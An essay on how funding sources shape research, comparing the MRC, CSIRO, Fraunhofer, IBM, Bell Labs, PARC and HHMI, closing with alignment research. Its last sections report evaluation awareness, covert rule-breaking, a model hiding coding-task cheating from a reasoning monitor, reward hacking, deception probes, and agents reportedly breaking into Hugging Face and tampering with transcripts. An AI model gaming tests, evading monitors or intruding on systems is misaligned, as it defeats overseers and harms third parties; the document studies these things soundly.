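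Several people who took part said the department wasn't competent to order biomedical research. Douglas Black, its second chief scientist, recalled that nobody there, himself included, could think of specific commissions worth close to £5 million. Davies (2018), in *Rothschild reversed*, argues that this explanation is too kind to the department. It had been commissioning other health research for years and spent £13.3 million on it in 1972–73. In 1971 Richard Cohen, who later became its first chief scientist, had listed subjects that the MRC was neglecting, including immunization, kidney dialysis and epidemiology.

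Davies blames the close ties between senior doctors in the two organizations. They negotiated the agreement among themselves and told the department's administrators afterward. Black, who had publicly opposed Rothschild's report, helped negotiate for the department while still chairing an MRC board.

Davies explains convincingly why the department hardly tried, but it is less certain that the department would have been a good customer. The gaps Cohen identified were mostly in public health and the treatment of patients, where an official can see what is missing. But an official who knows that dialysis patients need better treatment still doesn't know which experiment in cell biology to order.

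The MRC's existing research continued with little disruption. Its Cambridge laboratory produced two major advances, monoclonal antibodies in 1975 and Frederick Sanger's method of reading DNA in 1977, but there is no good reason to credit Rothschild for either. The MRC kept so much control that its history can't show how a demanding customer would have affected its science. Agriculture would be a better test, because the agricultural research council lost over half its budget and the ministry wanted to extend the rule. A 1979 government review judged that the new system was working well across departments, but the government was assessing its own policy, and the review dealt more with administration than with discoveries.

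### CSIRO's 30% target

Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, had built its reputation by helping farmers. By the mid-1980s the government wanted it to help manufacturers compete abroad, and critics complained that it did too much basic research. In 1988 the science minister told CSIRO to earn 30% of its income from outside sources. Upstill and Spurling (2020), in *Engaging with Australian industry*, put the usual share in the previous decade at 15–20%. CSIRO divided the target among its divisions, which passed it on to programs and individual projects, so scientists at every level had to think about who would pay for their work.

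CSIRO met the target. In *Changing Fortunes*, Lefroy and Porfirio (2017) calculate that its outside income rose from 24% of revenue in 1988–89 to an average of 36% over the years to 2014–15.

CSIRO also produced many more things that companies might use. It filed fewer than 50 Australian patent applications a year at the start of the 1980s and more than 300 in 1995. Only a few companies had grown out of its research before 1980, but 42 did between 1985 and 1995. By 2001 it had 1,981 private clients. CSIRO and Boeing formed an alliance in 1989 and were still starting new projects together thirty years later.

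The target was not the only cause of these results. During the same years, the government cut tariffs, which forced manufacturers to compete, and began a program of research centers shared with industry. CSIRO also reorganized its divisions around industries. Customers sometimes dropped work that had succeeded. The mining company BHP, for example, closed a technically successful waste-treatment project because its commercial strategy had changed.

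The effect on understanding is much harder to see. In its *Review of the External Earnings Targets Policy applying to the Science Authorities* (2001), the Australian Academy of Science accepted that the target had brought CSIRO closer to industry. But it worried that an annual target might shift effort from longer-term research to development and lead managers to prefer a fee now to royalties later. It had also heard that the target made collaboration harder, though it had difficulty naming a case where the target was the main reason. The Academy's concerns were informed, but its members had an interest in protecting research, and it did not estimate how much had been lost.

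CSIRO's most lucrative invention illustrates the worry about royalties. In the early 1990s its engineers drew on techniques they had used in radio astronomy to patent a way to send data quickly by radio inside buildings, where signals bounce off walls and blur together. The method became part of WiFi, and US lawsuits eventually brought CSIRO more than $500 million. Almost none of that money came in while the engineers were doing the work, so an annual target gave managers no reason to support them.

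Lab Online's *Review of science agency earnings* (2001) reported that the minister responsible thought the earnings target had made agencies more outward-looking but might now be hindering them. The government dropped the target after a review in 2002. According to Lefroy and Porfirio, it had unintentionally encouraged CSIRO to compete with private companies and to value earning capacity above the public good, and had discouraged innovation and collaboration.

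But outside income kept growing without a target and peaked at 51% of revenue in 2011. CSIRO (2026) reports that the government provided 59% of its A$1.554 billion revenue in 2024–25, but its staff dispute that this leaves plenty of money free of customers. One told the inquiry behind the Senate Economics References Committee's *Funding and Resourcing for the CSIRO* (2026) that managers had first expected outside partners to contribute 30%, then 50%, and more recently at least 70%. CSIRO's deputy chief executive replied that there was no uniform ratio.

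The dispute matters because a partner's contribution can tie up public money too. Suppose $60 of every $100 comes from the government and $40 from partners, and partners pay half the cost of each project they join. Their $40 then requires another $40 of public money, leaving only $20 for work that no partner asked for. Charging a customer less than the full cost has the same effect. The size of a laboratory's government grant therefore overstates how much research the laboratory can choose freely if part of the grant is committed to projects for partners or customers.

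### Fraunhofer's three thirds

Germany's Fraunhofer Society, founded in 1949, runs applied research institutes that depend heavily on contracts. Hohn's *Genese der Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft* describes its rapid decline in the early 1950s and its disputes over territory with the country's other research organizations.

In 1972 the government promised that Fraunhofer's public funding would rise with its contract revenue, and Fraunhofer (2024) credits this rule with the fast growth that followed. Decker and Dickert describe a bonus introduced in 1973 that matched money from industry one for one. An institute that earned more from customers therefore also gained money that no customer controlled. At CSIRO, by contrast, a new partner used up some of the money that no customer controlled, if the staff are right.

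Fraunhofer's bonus is a clever answer to the multitask problem. A bonus for deliverables normally draws time away from understanding, but this one pays for time that researchers can spend on other things. They don't have to spend it on understanding, though, and could use it to prepare for the next contract.

Fraunhofer's funding settled at roughly a third each from industry contracts, publicly funded projects and base funding. In 2019, base funding covered €746 million of its €2,295 million contract research budget, according to Fraunhofer. In 2024, industry contributed €867 million, or about 28% of that year's contract research, according to Fraunhofer IOF's *Jahresbericht / Annual Report 2025*. In the ten-hour example, a researcher who protects a third of her time produces a value of 4.7, close to the maximum of 5.

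In *Bridging the Gap Between Science and Industry*, Klingner and Behlau call the funding model one reason for Fraunhofer's success. Fraunhofer's growth shows that companies keep buying, but it shows little about whether anyone learned why the products work.

The MP3 audio format is Fraunhofer's best-known product. A loud sound hides quieter sounds close to it in pitch, so a computer can discard the hidden ones and store a song in about a tenth of the space. Hearing researchers had studied this effect for decades before engineers at a Fraunhofer institute in Erlangen, working with the local university and other partners, turned it into a practical format. The engineers had to run listening tests to learn what people would notice. Much of the money came from a publicly funded European project on digital radio, so the format was not an ordinary industrial order.

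Fraunhofer can specialize in this kind of work because Germany also pays for universities and for the Max Planck Society, whose institutes do mostly basic research. Fraunhofer's base funding goes to "precompetitive" research, which is too early for companies to compete over but is usually aimed at a use. If alignment research had institutes like Max Planck's, it would matter less whether companies like Goodfire produced deep explanations.

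### IBM sends its researchers to customers

IBM turned to customers during a financial crisis. Its research division had long relied on corporate money, and scientists at its Zurich laboratory won Nobel Prizes in 1986 for a microscope that can show single atoms and in 1987 for a new family of superconductors. IBM lost nearly $16 billion between 1991 and 1993, and it cut research and development spending from about $6.5 billion in 1992 to about $4.4 billion in 1994.

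Louis Gerstner, who took over IBM in 1993, wanted it to earn much more from services. James McGroddy, the director of research, began sending researchers out to work on customers' problems. A program called First-of-a-Kind later made this routine. Researchers built a prototype for a customer whose problem IBM expected other companies to share, and the customer tried it in its own business. IBM wanted something it could sell again, so its researchers, unlike ordinary contractors, had a reason to prefer general solutions.

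IBM's work on retail data shows what contact between researchers and customers could produce. Around 1990, retailers began recording every sale with bar codes, but many didn't know what to do with the data. In 1993, Rakesh Agrawal and his colleagues at IBM's laboratory in San Jose posed the general problem of finding every group of products that customers often buy together. A shop with 1,000 products has about 166 million possible groups of three, too many to check one by one. The next year, Agrawal and Ramakrishnan Srikant published a fast method based on the fact that a group can be common only if every smaller group within it is common. If few people buy bread and candles together, the computer can skip every larger group that contains both.

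The method works on any records of this form, and people soon used it far outside shops. So a vague complaint from customers led to a general, public tool. But the tool finds patterns without explaining them, so a shop that learns that two products sell together still doesn't know why, or whether they will next year.

The best physics from the same laboratory in those years came from work that no outside customer had ordered. In 1988 two European groups discovered that a stack of very thin magnetic and nonmagnetic layers changes its electrical resistance sharply in a magnetic field. Stuart Parkin of IBM found around 1990 that the effect occurs in many combinations of metals and that it repeatedly grows and shrinks as the nonmagnetic layer gets thicker. This gave physicists a regularity to explain and engineers a way to choose the layers. IBM put the effect into the reading heads of its disk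 drives in 1997. Parkin had a use in mind, since IBM sold disk drives, but he started before the crisis.

IBM is the hardest of the four cases to evaluate. It had no equivalent of Britain's auditors, and it cut research while redirecting it, so either change could explain a decline in basic physics. The same difficulty affects the history of Bell Labs after AT&T's breakup. IBM's research division survived, which was far from certain in 1993, and visiting customers helped the division show the rest of the company what it was for.

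### Customers who know what they want

| | Could customers specify what they needed? | Money free of contracts | Effect on tools | Effect on understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRC, 1973–81 | Partly, but the health department seldom tried | About three-quarters, and in practice nearly all | Little visible | Little visible |
| CSIRO, from 1988 | Established companies often could | At most about 70% under the target, less after matching | More patents, new companies and clients | Unmeasured; critics feared a shift to short-term work |
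| Fraunhofer, from 1972 | Usually, for industrial contracts | About a third | Strong, with steady demand from industry | Modest; other institutes do most basic research |
| IBM, from 1993 | Often not; researchers helped to define the problem | No fixed share; IBM set the research budget | General methods as well as single solutions | Unclear, because IBM also cut research |

We can't infer the ideal share of free money from four cases, particularly when "free" means something different in each. The MRC had the largest share and did the deepest science, but its laboratories were outstanding both before and after the Rothschild reforms. Fraunhofer was never meant to do that kind of science, and it had the smallest share.

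The first column is more informative. A customer who can state exactly what he needs usually needs a tool, and he can tell when he has it. This works well for Boeing and its suppliers of new coatings. A customer who can only describe a problem leaves more room for research, provided somebody turns the problem into a general question. Agrawal's group did this for retailers, and systems engineers at Bell Labs did it for the telephone network. Britain's health department created a chief scientist post for this purpose, but appointed people who opposed having such a post.

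None of the best explanations in these histories came from work that an outside customer had specified. The MRC chose its own projects, IBM funded its physicists with corporate money, and the engineers behind WiFi and MP3 borrowed from radio astronomy and the study of hearing. That fits the multitask model, though the examples are few and famous. Confidentiality could produce the same pattern, because companies often keep what they learn from contract work secret. A customer may well have an explanation as good as Nyquist's in its files, but researchers who have to align other companies' models couldn't use it.

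## How much depended on secure, patient money

IBM paid Stuart Parkin out of its own income, so he could study magnetic layers that no outside customer had asked about. Bell Labs' funding was even more secure. Kelly, Fisk and Pierce credited its success to how they ran it, but some economists give more credit to AT&T's market position, which let the company employ good scientists for decades without worrying much about competitors. If the economists are right, a startup that copies Kelly's methods without an income like AT&T's will lack the more important cause of Bell Labs' success.

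### A charge on every telephone bill

AT&T's local telephone companies paid their parent company about 2.5% of their revenue for central services, and part of this money funded research at Bell Labs. According to the National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006), state regulators approved the arrangement, which supported research for almost sixty years. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, paid for most of the development of particular products.

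Regulators set telephone rates to cover AT&T's costs plus a reasonable profit, so the company could pass the cost of research on to its subscribers. This changes Arrow's calculation, because a company can afford research that earns less than it costs if subscribers cover the cost. Unlike Goodfire's customers, AT&T's subscribers couldn't take their business elsewhere, and few of them probably knew they were supporting solid-state physics.

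The monopoly also made slow projects sensible. Bell Labs began researching lasers in the 1950s, and AT&T did not build nationwide fiber-optic networks until the 1980s. AT&T could wait because it expected to be running the telephone system whenever the research paid off. Charles Townes, who helped develop the theory of the laser, told MIT Technology Review that Bell Labs "could be different from other companies because it was a monopoly".

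Secure money may have been necessary, but it clearly wasn't enough. Most countries had a telephone monopoly in those years, usually a government one, and none produced a second Bell Labs. Britain's Post Office came closest during the war, when its engineers built Colossus, one of the first electronic computers. AT&T had its monopoly for years before Kelly took over research, and Invention & Technology describes the laboratory's early commitment to basic research as hit-or-miss.

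### What AT&T gave up in 1956

In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T for monopolizing telephone equipment and asked a court to separate it from Western Electric. Under a settlement reached in January 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric and its telephone monopoly, but it had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and any later ones at reasonable royalties. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

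*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compares inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on similar patents from other owners. The free licenses increased follow-on invention by 17%, mostly at young and small companies. The increase came entirely from fields other than telephone equipment. AT&T still bought nearly all its equipment from Western Electric, so rival telephone equipment makers had almost nobody to sell to, even with free licenses.

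The decree also gave AT&T less reason to keep some of its work to itself. Bell Labs programmers wrote the Unix operating system, but AT&T could not go into the software business, so it gave Unix to universities, where it became very popular.

Invention & Technology dates the decline of Bell Labs from this decree, which kept it out of computers just as startups began offering scientists a chance to get rich. That account describes electronics fairly well, since Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit and Intel made the first microprocessor, but it is much less convincing for physics. Bell Labs published 66 papers in Physical Review in 1956 and 1957, when only three universities and two national laboratories published more, and Penzias and Wilson later found the radiation left over from the early universe. The decree limited what AT&T could earn from discoveries outside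 its business but left the charge on telephone bills in place, and deep research continued.

### After the breakup

In 1974 William Baker, by then president of Bell Labs, told a Senate subcommittee that breaking up the Bell System "will destroy Bell Laboratories", Physics Today reported. Ten years later, after another antitrust case, AT&T gave up its local telephone businesses, which became seven independent regional companies. About 3,000 of Bell Labs' 22,000 employees left to form a laboratory for the regional companies. AT&T kept the rest and paid for their research from its corporate budget.

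Baker was wrong about the first few years. The budget and staff continued to grow, and researchers kept making discoveries. Steven Chu used laser light to cool atoms almost to a standstill in 1985, and Arthur Ashkin used it to hold tiny particles in place in 1986. Both later won Nobel Prizes. In 1994 Peter Shor proved that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly, which would break much of the world's encryption.

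Perhaps secure money mattered less than the economists think, or perhaps Bell Labs was still benefiting from people and habits it acquired under the monopoly. Ashkin fits the second explanation, since he had been moving particles with light there since about 1970. Shor fits it less well because he arrived after the breakup.

Pressure on the researchers increased after AT&T divided itself into business units in 1989. The next year Penzias, by then the head of research, reorganized the laboratory around the company's more immediate needs. About half the researchers began joint projects with business units that had milestones and timetables. Managers expanded software and networking research and cut back robotics and superconductivity. The physical sciences shrank from roughly 80% of research to 50%.

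Robert Dynes, a superconductivity expert who left Bell Labs for the University of California at San Diego, said good basic research was still possible at the labs, but "the really important yardstick is its relevance for the company's business". So many other researchers moved to the University of California at Santa Barbara that their old colleagues called it Bell Labs West.

In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent Technologies. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Bell Telephone Laboratories*, 75% of Bell Labs' staff went to Lucent and the rest stayed at AT&T. Two years later MIT Technology Review found Bell Labs thriving under Lucent. Its physical scientists had led the world in citations from 1990 to 1997, with nearly 19,000 to IBM's 13,020. In the laboratory that did most of the long-range physics, nearly half the work had a horizon of more than twenty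 years.

Some of the scientists also liked the new arrangement. Tony Tyson, an astrophysicist who mapped the invisible matter around distant galaxies, had helped develop image-processing software that Lucent could use to find faults in semiconductors. He thought the tension between science and the company's needs was healthy, and that without it researchers would be "sitting in the Ivory Tower doing nothing for anybody".

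This didn't last, so it isn't good evidence for closer ties to customers. Lucent's shares had risen 430% since April 1996, and a company doing that well can afford to employ an astrophysicist. When the telecommunications market collapsed a few years later, Lucent cut Bell Labs heavily, especially in the physical sciences. In 2008, after Lucent had merged with the French company Alcatel, Nature reported that only four scientists at Bell Labs still worked on fundamental physics.

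Charles Shank, who left after AT&T eliminated the electronics laboratory he ran, thought a basic research laboratory needs stable, long-term resources above all. A scientific culture takes years to build, he said, "but you can sure tear it apart in a hurry".

The breakup of the Bell System was better for invention in the country as a whole. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19% because companies with no connection to Bell patented more. Bell's successors patented less but produced as many top inventions as before. But scientific laws like Nyquist's aren't patented, so the study can't show whether the country produced more or fewer explanations after the breakup.

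### Xerox had the money but not the ties

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970 and paid for it with profits from its patent-protected copier business. It hired some of the best computer scientists in the country and gave them years to work. By 1973 they had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a screen that could show pictures as well as text. They also developed Ethernet, which connected the Altos to one another and to a laser printer.

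Xerox never put the Alto on general sale. Its copier engineers were near Rochester, New York, across the country from PARC, and its headquarters were in Connecticut. It had nobody like Kelly's systems engineers to carry problems and results between them and PARC. Xerox finally introduced a successor, the Star, in 1981 at more than $16,000 per workstation. IBM's first personal computer came out the same year at about a tenth of that price. Apple, whose engineers had visited PARC in 1979, made the mouse and windows popular.

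The laser printer did much better. Gary Starkweather had started developing it at Xerox's laboratory near Rochester, where his manager disapproved, and moved to PARC to continue. Xerox began selling the printer in 1977 and earned billions of dollars from it. The company could build it around a copier and already had people who knew how to sell such machines.

Judged by the understanding it produced, PARC did better than the usual story of a company wasting its research suggests. Stuart Card and two colleagues, for instance, timed people selecting text with a mouse, a joystick and two kinds of keys. With the mouse, each doubling of the distance to a target of the same size added only about a tenth of a second. Earlier experiments had found nearly the same figure for the bare hand, so the limit came from the person, and no other hand-held pointer was likely to be much faster. Engineers elsewhere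 could use this general explanation. Xerox lost a great deal of money because of its weak ties to PARC, but everyone else lost rather little because the researchers published and changed jobs.

### Why large companies did less science

The changes at Bell Labs and Xerox were part of a wider decline, which Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon, Andrea Patacconi and Jungkyu Suh examined in a 2019 paper. In surveys by the National Science Foundation, basic and applied research together fell from about 30% of American companies' research and development spending in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015, with development making up the rest. Company scientists also published less, although their employers continued to patent.

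Three of the four economists had earlier found that, between 1980 and 2006, stock market investors came to place less value on a company's scientific papers but not on its patents. So companies still wanted to use science but had less reason to produce it themselves.

The 2019 paper offers several explanations. Companies concentrated on fewer businesses, so an unexpected discovery was less likely to fit one of them. Competition increased, and rivals became better at using what a company published. Universities and startups became a good alternative source of inventions, and weaker antitrust enforcement made those inventions easier to buy. In Arrow's terms, some of these changes reduced the share of the benefits of research that a company could keep, and others let it get the benefits without doing the research.

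The new arrangement can work very well. NBER's example is the messenger RNA vaccines for COVID-19. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania did some of the basic science, startups such as BioNTech and Moderna developed key parts of the technology, and Pfizer tested and manufactured one of the vaccines. But Arora and his colleagues doubt that universities and startups can fully replace the old laboratories, which could put people from many disciplines to work on one practical problem, as Kelly did with semiconductors.

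These measures can't show how much understanding companies stopped producing, because a company that publishes less may be keeping its science secret, and the surveys depend on how companies label their own spending. Large companies did cut back as their markets became less secure, which supports the economists who emphasize market position, but it doesn't show that a secure market position would have led to the transistor without Kelly.

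### The price of one failure

Secure money lets research continue longer and lets researchers survive a failure. *Motivating Innovation*, by the economist Gustavo Manso (2011), helps separate these two advantages by modeling a choice between a known method and a new one that will probably fail.

Suppose a known method earns 5 in each period. A new method has a 30% chance of working and earning 12 in every period. Otherwise it earns nothing, and the researcher finds this out after one period. Over a single period, the new method earns 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 on average, so the known method is better.

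Over three periods, a new method that works earns 36. If it fails, the researcher has lost one period but can return to the known method and earn 10 in the other two. The new method is now worth

0.3 × 36 + 0.7 × 10 = 17.8

compared with 15 for the known method. But if one failure ends the funding, the 10 disappears, and the new method is worth only 10.8.

| Periods | Known method | New method, with a return to the known one after failure | New method, if failure ends the funding |
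|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.7 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.8 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 67.5 | 36 |

If a failure ends the funding, the new method never catches up, however long a success could continue. A researcher would try it only if its chance of working were at least 42%, whereas a researcher with three periods and permission to fail should try anything with a chance above about 19%. So a funder who promises ten years but closes the laboratory after one bad result has not really offered patient money.

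The researcher also needs to learn about a failure quickly. If it takes two periods to discover that the new method doesn't work, only one is left for the known method, and the value over three periods falls to 14.3, slightly less than the known method earns. Even a patient funder should then prefer the known method. Customers can help because they quickly notice when a tool doesn't work.

Manso's model has two periods and allows for researchers who do nothing. Someone whose position is secure regardless of results may stop working, so the best contract tolerates early failure and pays well for later success. A person who fails first and then succeeds can earn more than one who succeeds first and then fails. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also pushes people toward methods they already know.

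Ederer and Manso, in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation*, tested the idea by having people run a simulated lemonade stand for twenty periods. Players could adjust the previous manager's recipe or try a new location. Those paid only according to profits from the second half explored more and did better than those who received a fixed wage or a share of all profits. This is encouraging, but the lemonade stand gave clear results within minutes, while Carothers spent two years making long molecules.

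### Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a biologist at the University of Utah, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter a chosen gene in a mammal's cells, was almost certain to fail. They gave him the grant but advised him to drop the third project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway. Without good results by the next review, he would have lost his funding. When he applied again in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

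Few scientists would take that risk. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) examined whether more would under different funding terms. A typical NIH grant paid for a particular project and came up for renewal after three to five years. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, funded people instead of projects, usually for five years, and let them change direction whenever they liked. The first review was lenient, and anyone who failed a review still received two more years of funding while looking for other money. In the example above, those two years make the new method worth trying.

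The economists compared 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly depended on NIH grants. A simple comparison would have been unfair because the institute had picked people who were already doing unusually well. So they dropped 49 scientists who had no good match in the other group and gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the investigators. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

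By the study's preferred estimate, the appointment increased a scientist's number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also moved further from their earlier subjects and took up newer ones. They published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, which would be harder to explain if the institute had merely picked the most talented people.

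For about three years after the appointments, the two groups published at about the same rate. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, so a funder who judged them at three would have seen no benefit.

But the institute did not choose at random, and its juries may have recognized scientists who were about to try something bold. It also gave its investigators a lot of money. Per dollar, they published no more papers than the scientists on NIH grants, so bigger budgets could explain some of the effect. The investigators also received detailed criticism from leading scientists, which would be expensive to provide for thousands of people. Azoulay and colleagues accept that the results may not apply to less exceptional researchers. And citations to papers, like citations in patents, don't measure understanding.

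The institute's patience also had limits. It ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second, when recent work counted for much more. This is closer to what Bolton did at DuPont than to Polanyi's ideal of leaving scientists alone.

### OpenAI's 20%

The largest AI companies could offer similar terms, and OpenAI once promised to. In July 2023 it created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. Few customers were asking for this research, but OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort, spread over the four years.

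That December the team published an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. They used a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2 to label training examples for GPT-4. With an added training method, GPT-4 did far better than its supervisor on language tasks, though not as well as it did with correct labels. The weak model stood in for people, who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

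Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors.

OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company added more. For example, if OpenAI had started with 100 units and doubled its total every year, it would have had 800 after three years, and the team's 20 units would have been 2.5% of that. AT&T's research money, by contrast, rose with the company's revenue, and state regulators had approved the charge for it. Nobody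 outside OpenAI could check whether the Superalignment team got its share.

### Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI since 2025

Meta is a harder test of the economists' argument because its advertising business is about as profitable as any monopoly. The company earned $62 billion in 2024. Its basic research laboratory, FAIR, opened in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who had developed neural networks for reading handwriting at Bell Labs. FAIR published freely for years and gave away widely used software. But in October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, while sparing the new group building its most advanced models. The next month LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company.

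Meta could easily have afforded to keep FAIR as it was, but unlike AT&T, it faced competition in the field its researchers were studying. Profits from one market may therefore do little to protect research in another where the company fears falling behind.

Google DeepMind has a similarly wealthy owner and has become more careful about publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had tightened its internal reviews and could delay papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategically important. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing anything like the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. These limits seem to affect safety research less. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and their colleagues there published a detailed account of their methods, including the ones that had disappointed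 them.

Accounts differ on whether basic research at OpenAI is shrinking. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company was favoring improvements to ChatGPT over longer-term work, and that several senior researchers had left as a result. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, replied that foundational research still accounted for most of its computing power and investment. Both could be right, because a company can count experiments for its next model as foundational research even if they explain very little. Gao's small, readable models are a better example of research meant to explain something, and OpenAI was still paying for them a year and a half after it dissolved the Superalignment team.

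## Do AI customers pay for what alignment needs to know?

OpenAI can fund Gao's small models with revenue from ChatGPT. Goodfire has no comparable income, so what it learns will depend more on what its customers want to know. The multitask model did not settle how much understanding customer work yields. For alignment, it also matters what that understanding is about, because a laboratory could learn a great deal about genomes and still be unable to tell whether a model is deceiving its developers.

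### Five questions that alignment depends on

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on its alignment tests partly because it recognized them, so researchers need to know whether models behave the same when they believe someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes several relevant joint projects with OpenAI. In one from 2025, OpenAI trained its o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and Apollo tested the result. Covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%, but the trained model also remarked more often that someone was testing it, and it behaved better when it thought so. A retailer with a chatbot has little reason to pay for research on this effect, since it can watch the chatbot at work, but a developer deciding whether to release a model must rely mostly on tests.

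Developers also need to know whether a monitor still works after they have trained a model against it. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that they had penalized a reasoning model whenever its written thoughts revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks, and that it learned to keep cheating without writing about it. Goodfire has an interest in this question because it both sells monitors and uses them in training.

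Rakuten doesn't need to know whether findings carry over to more capable models, because it can test a monitor on the model it uses today and replace the monitor when it replaces the model. OpenAI and Anthropic would like to know before they train the next model, but little published work helps them. Even one of the better attempts, OpenAI's experiment with a weak supervisor for GPT-4, used a stand-in for the real problem.

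Detecting deception is hard because nobody has a collection of known cases to learn from. In February 2025 Apollo trained probes on simple examples in which a model followed instructions to lie, then tested them on more realistic staged cases, such as a model that concealed insider trading. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies, but Apollo still considered them too weak to rely on. Later that year, Google DeepMind researchers argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Without such examples, even a 99% score on staged cases is weak evidence that a probe would catch real deception.

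How training produces goals is perhaps the deepest of these problems. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, models can increasingly favor what their grader prefers over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leaders say they want. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in other settings. Both are useful case studies, but neither would let a developer predict what goals a new training run will produce. A company that buys a finished model can't do much with an understanding of how training produces goals, because it doesn't control the training.

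| Question | Does a customer want the answer now? | What researchers have published |
|---|---|---|
| Do models behave the same when they believe someone is testing them? | AI developers do. Most other customers can watch the model in use. | Work on Sonnet 4.5 and o3 shows that the belief matters, but nobody can remove it reliably. |
| Does a monitor still work after developers train a model against it? | Developers do, and so do companies that sell monitors. | Several experiments, in which some models learned to evade the monitor. |
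| Do findings carry over to more capable models? | Developers do. Others can test again when they change models. | Very little beyond stand-ins such as OpenAI's weak supervisor. |
| How can anyone detect deception without known examples? | Developers do. Some businesses have an easier version of the problem. | Probes that do well on staged cases, with no agreed way to measure them on real ones. |
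| How does training produce goals? | Developers do, because they can change the training. | Case studies of particular models, but no theory that predicts a new one. |

AI developers want all five answers, and hardly anyone else wants more than one or two. Whether customers will pay for alignment research therefore depends heavily on who the customers are.

### What a retailer and a biology startup bought

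Rakuten's privacy monitor had to work on real queries after being trained on invented ones. Goodfire reported that classifiers using sparse autoencoder features handled this change better than ordinary probes. They also matched GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model that read the queries directly, at about a fifteenth of the cost. This is a good result for a business that handles many messages. It is weaker evidence that such classifiers could detect deception, because a model that lies when a researcher tells it to may have little in common internally with one that lies for its own reasons.

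The work with Prima Mente, a startup that studies brain disease, produced better science. Prima Mente had trained a model on DNA and its chemical marks, including DNA fragments circulating in the blood. The model could help distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it, but nobody knew which features of the data it used. Goodfire reported in January 2026 that much of the signal came from the lengths of the fragments. It then built a far simpler classifier on those lengths, which generalized better to a separate group of patients than classifiers based on other known markers.

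An explanation that predicts results in new patients, and that other laboratories can test without the original model, can reasonably be called understanding. It needs larger studies before doctors use it, partly because the way a laboratory handles blood can also affect fragment lengths. The project is good evidence that interpretability can extract true and unfamiliar findings from a model. But Prima Mente paid to learn about Alzheimer's disease, and the result answers none of the five questions about alignment.

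### Probes that detect cheating

Reward hacking, or collecting a reward without doing what it was for, is much closer to what alignment researchers worry about. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to work out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) looked for reward hacking in three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. On three common tests of AI agents, the models hacked the reward in 50% to 96% of runs.

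Those rates cover a wide range of behavior. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory after being told to work the problem out, and reasoning about hidden tests. Both are much less serious than breaking into a company, but a developer who trains a model on such runs is still rewarding it for things the developer did not want.

To find a sign of cheating inside the models, the researchers used simple synthetic code examples. They took the average internal activity on examples with cheating, subtracted the average on examples without it, and got a direction:

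v = average(cheating) − average(honest)

The score of a new piece of activity h is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in v. If a model had only two internal numbers, with an average of (3, 1) when it cheats and (1, 1) when it doesn't, then v would be (2, 0), and the second number wouldn't affect the score. New activity of (4, 5) would score 8, and (1, 5) would score 2. The arithmetic is the same for real models, which have thousands of such numbers.

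A direction found this way might only reflect an incidental feature of the code examples, so Goodfire looked for the ordinary internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described chip makers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in real use. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps but cheated by hiding information in the images. Neither passage resembles the code examples, which is decent evidence that the direction represents something like gaming a measure.

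Goodfire then built probes to detect the signal. It reports that they generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that another AI model misses when reading the agent's written reasoning. The second result matters because the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts, but it doesn't show how many cases both methods miss. The experiments also used open models, not the private ones behind the incident.

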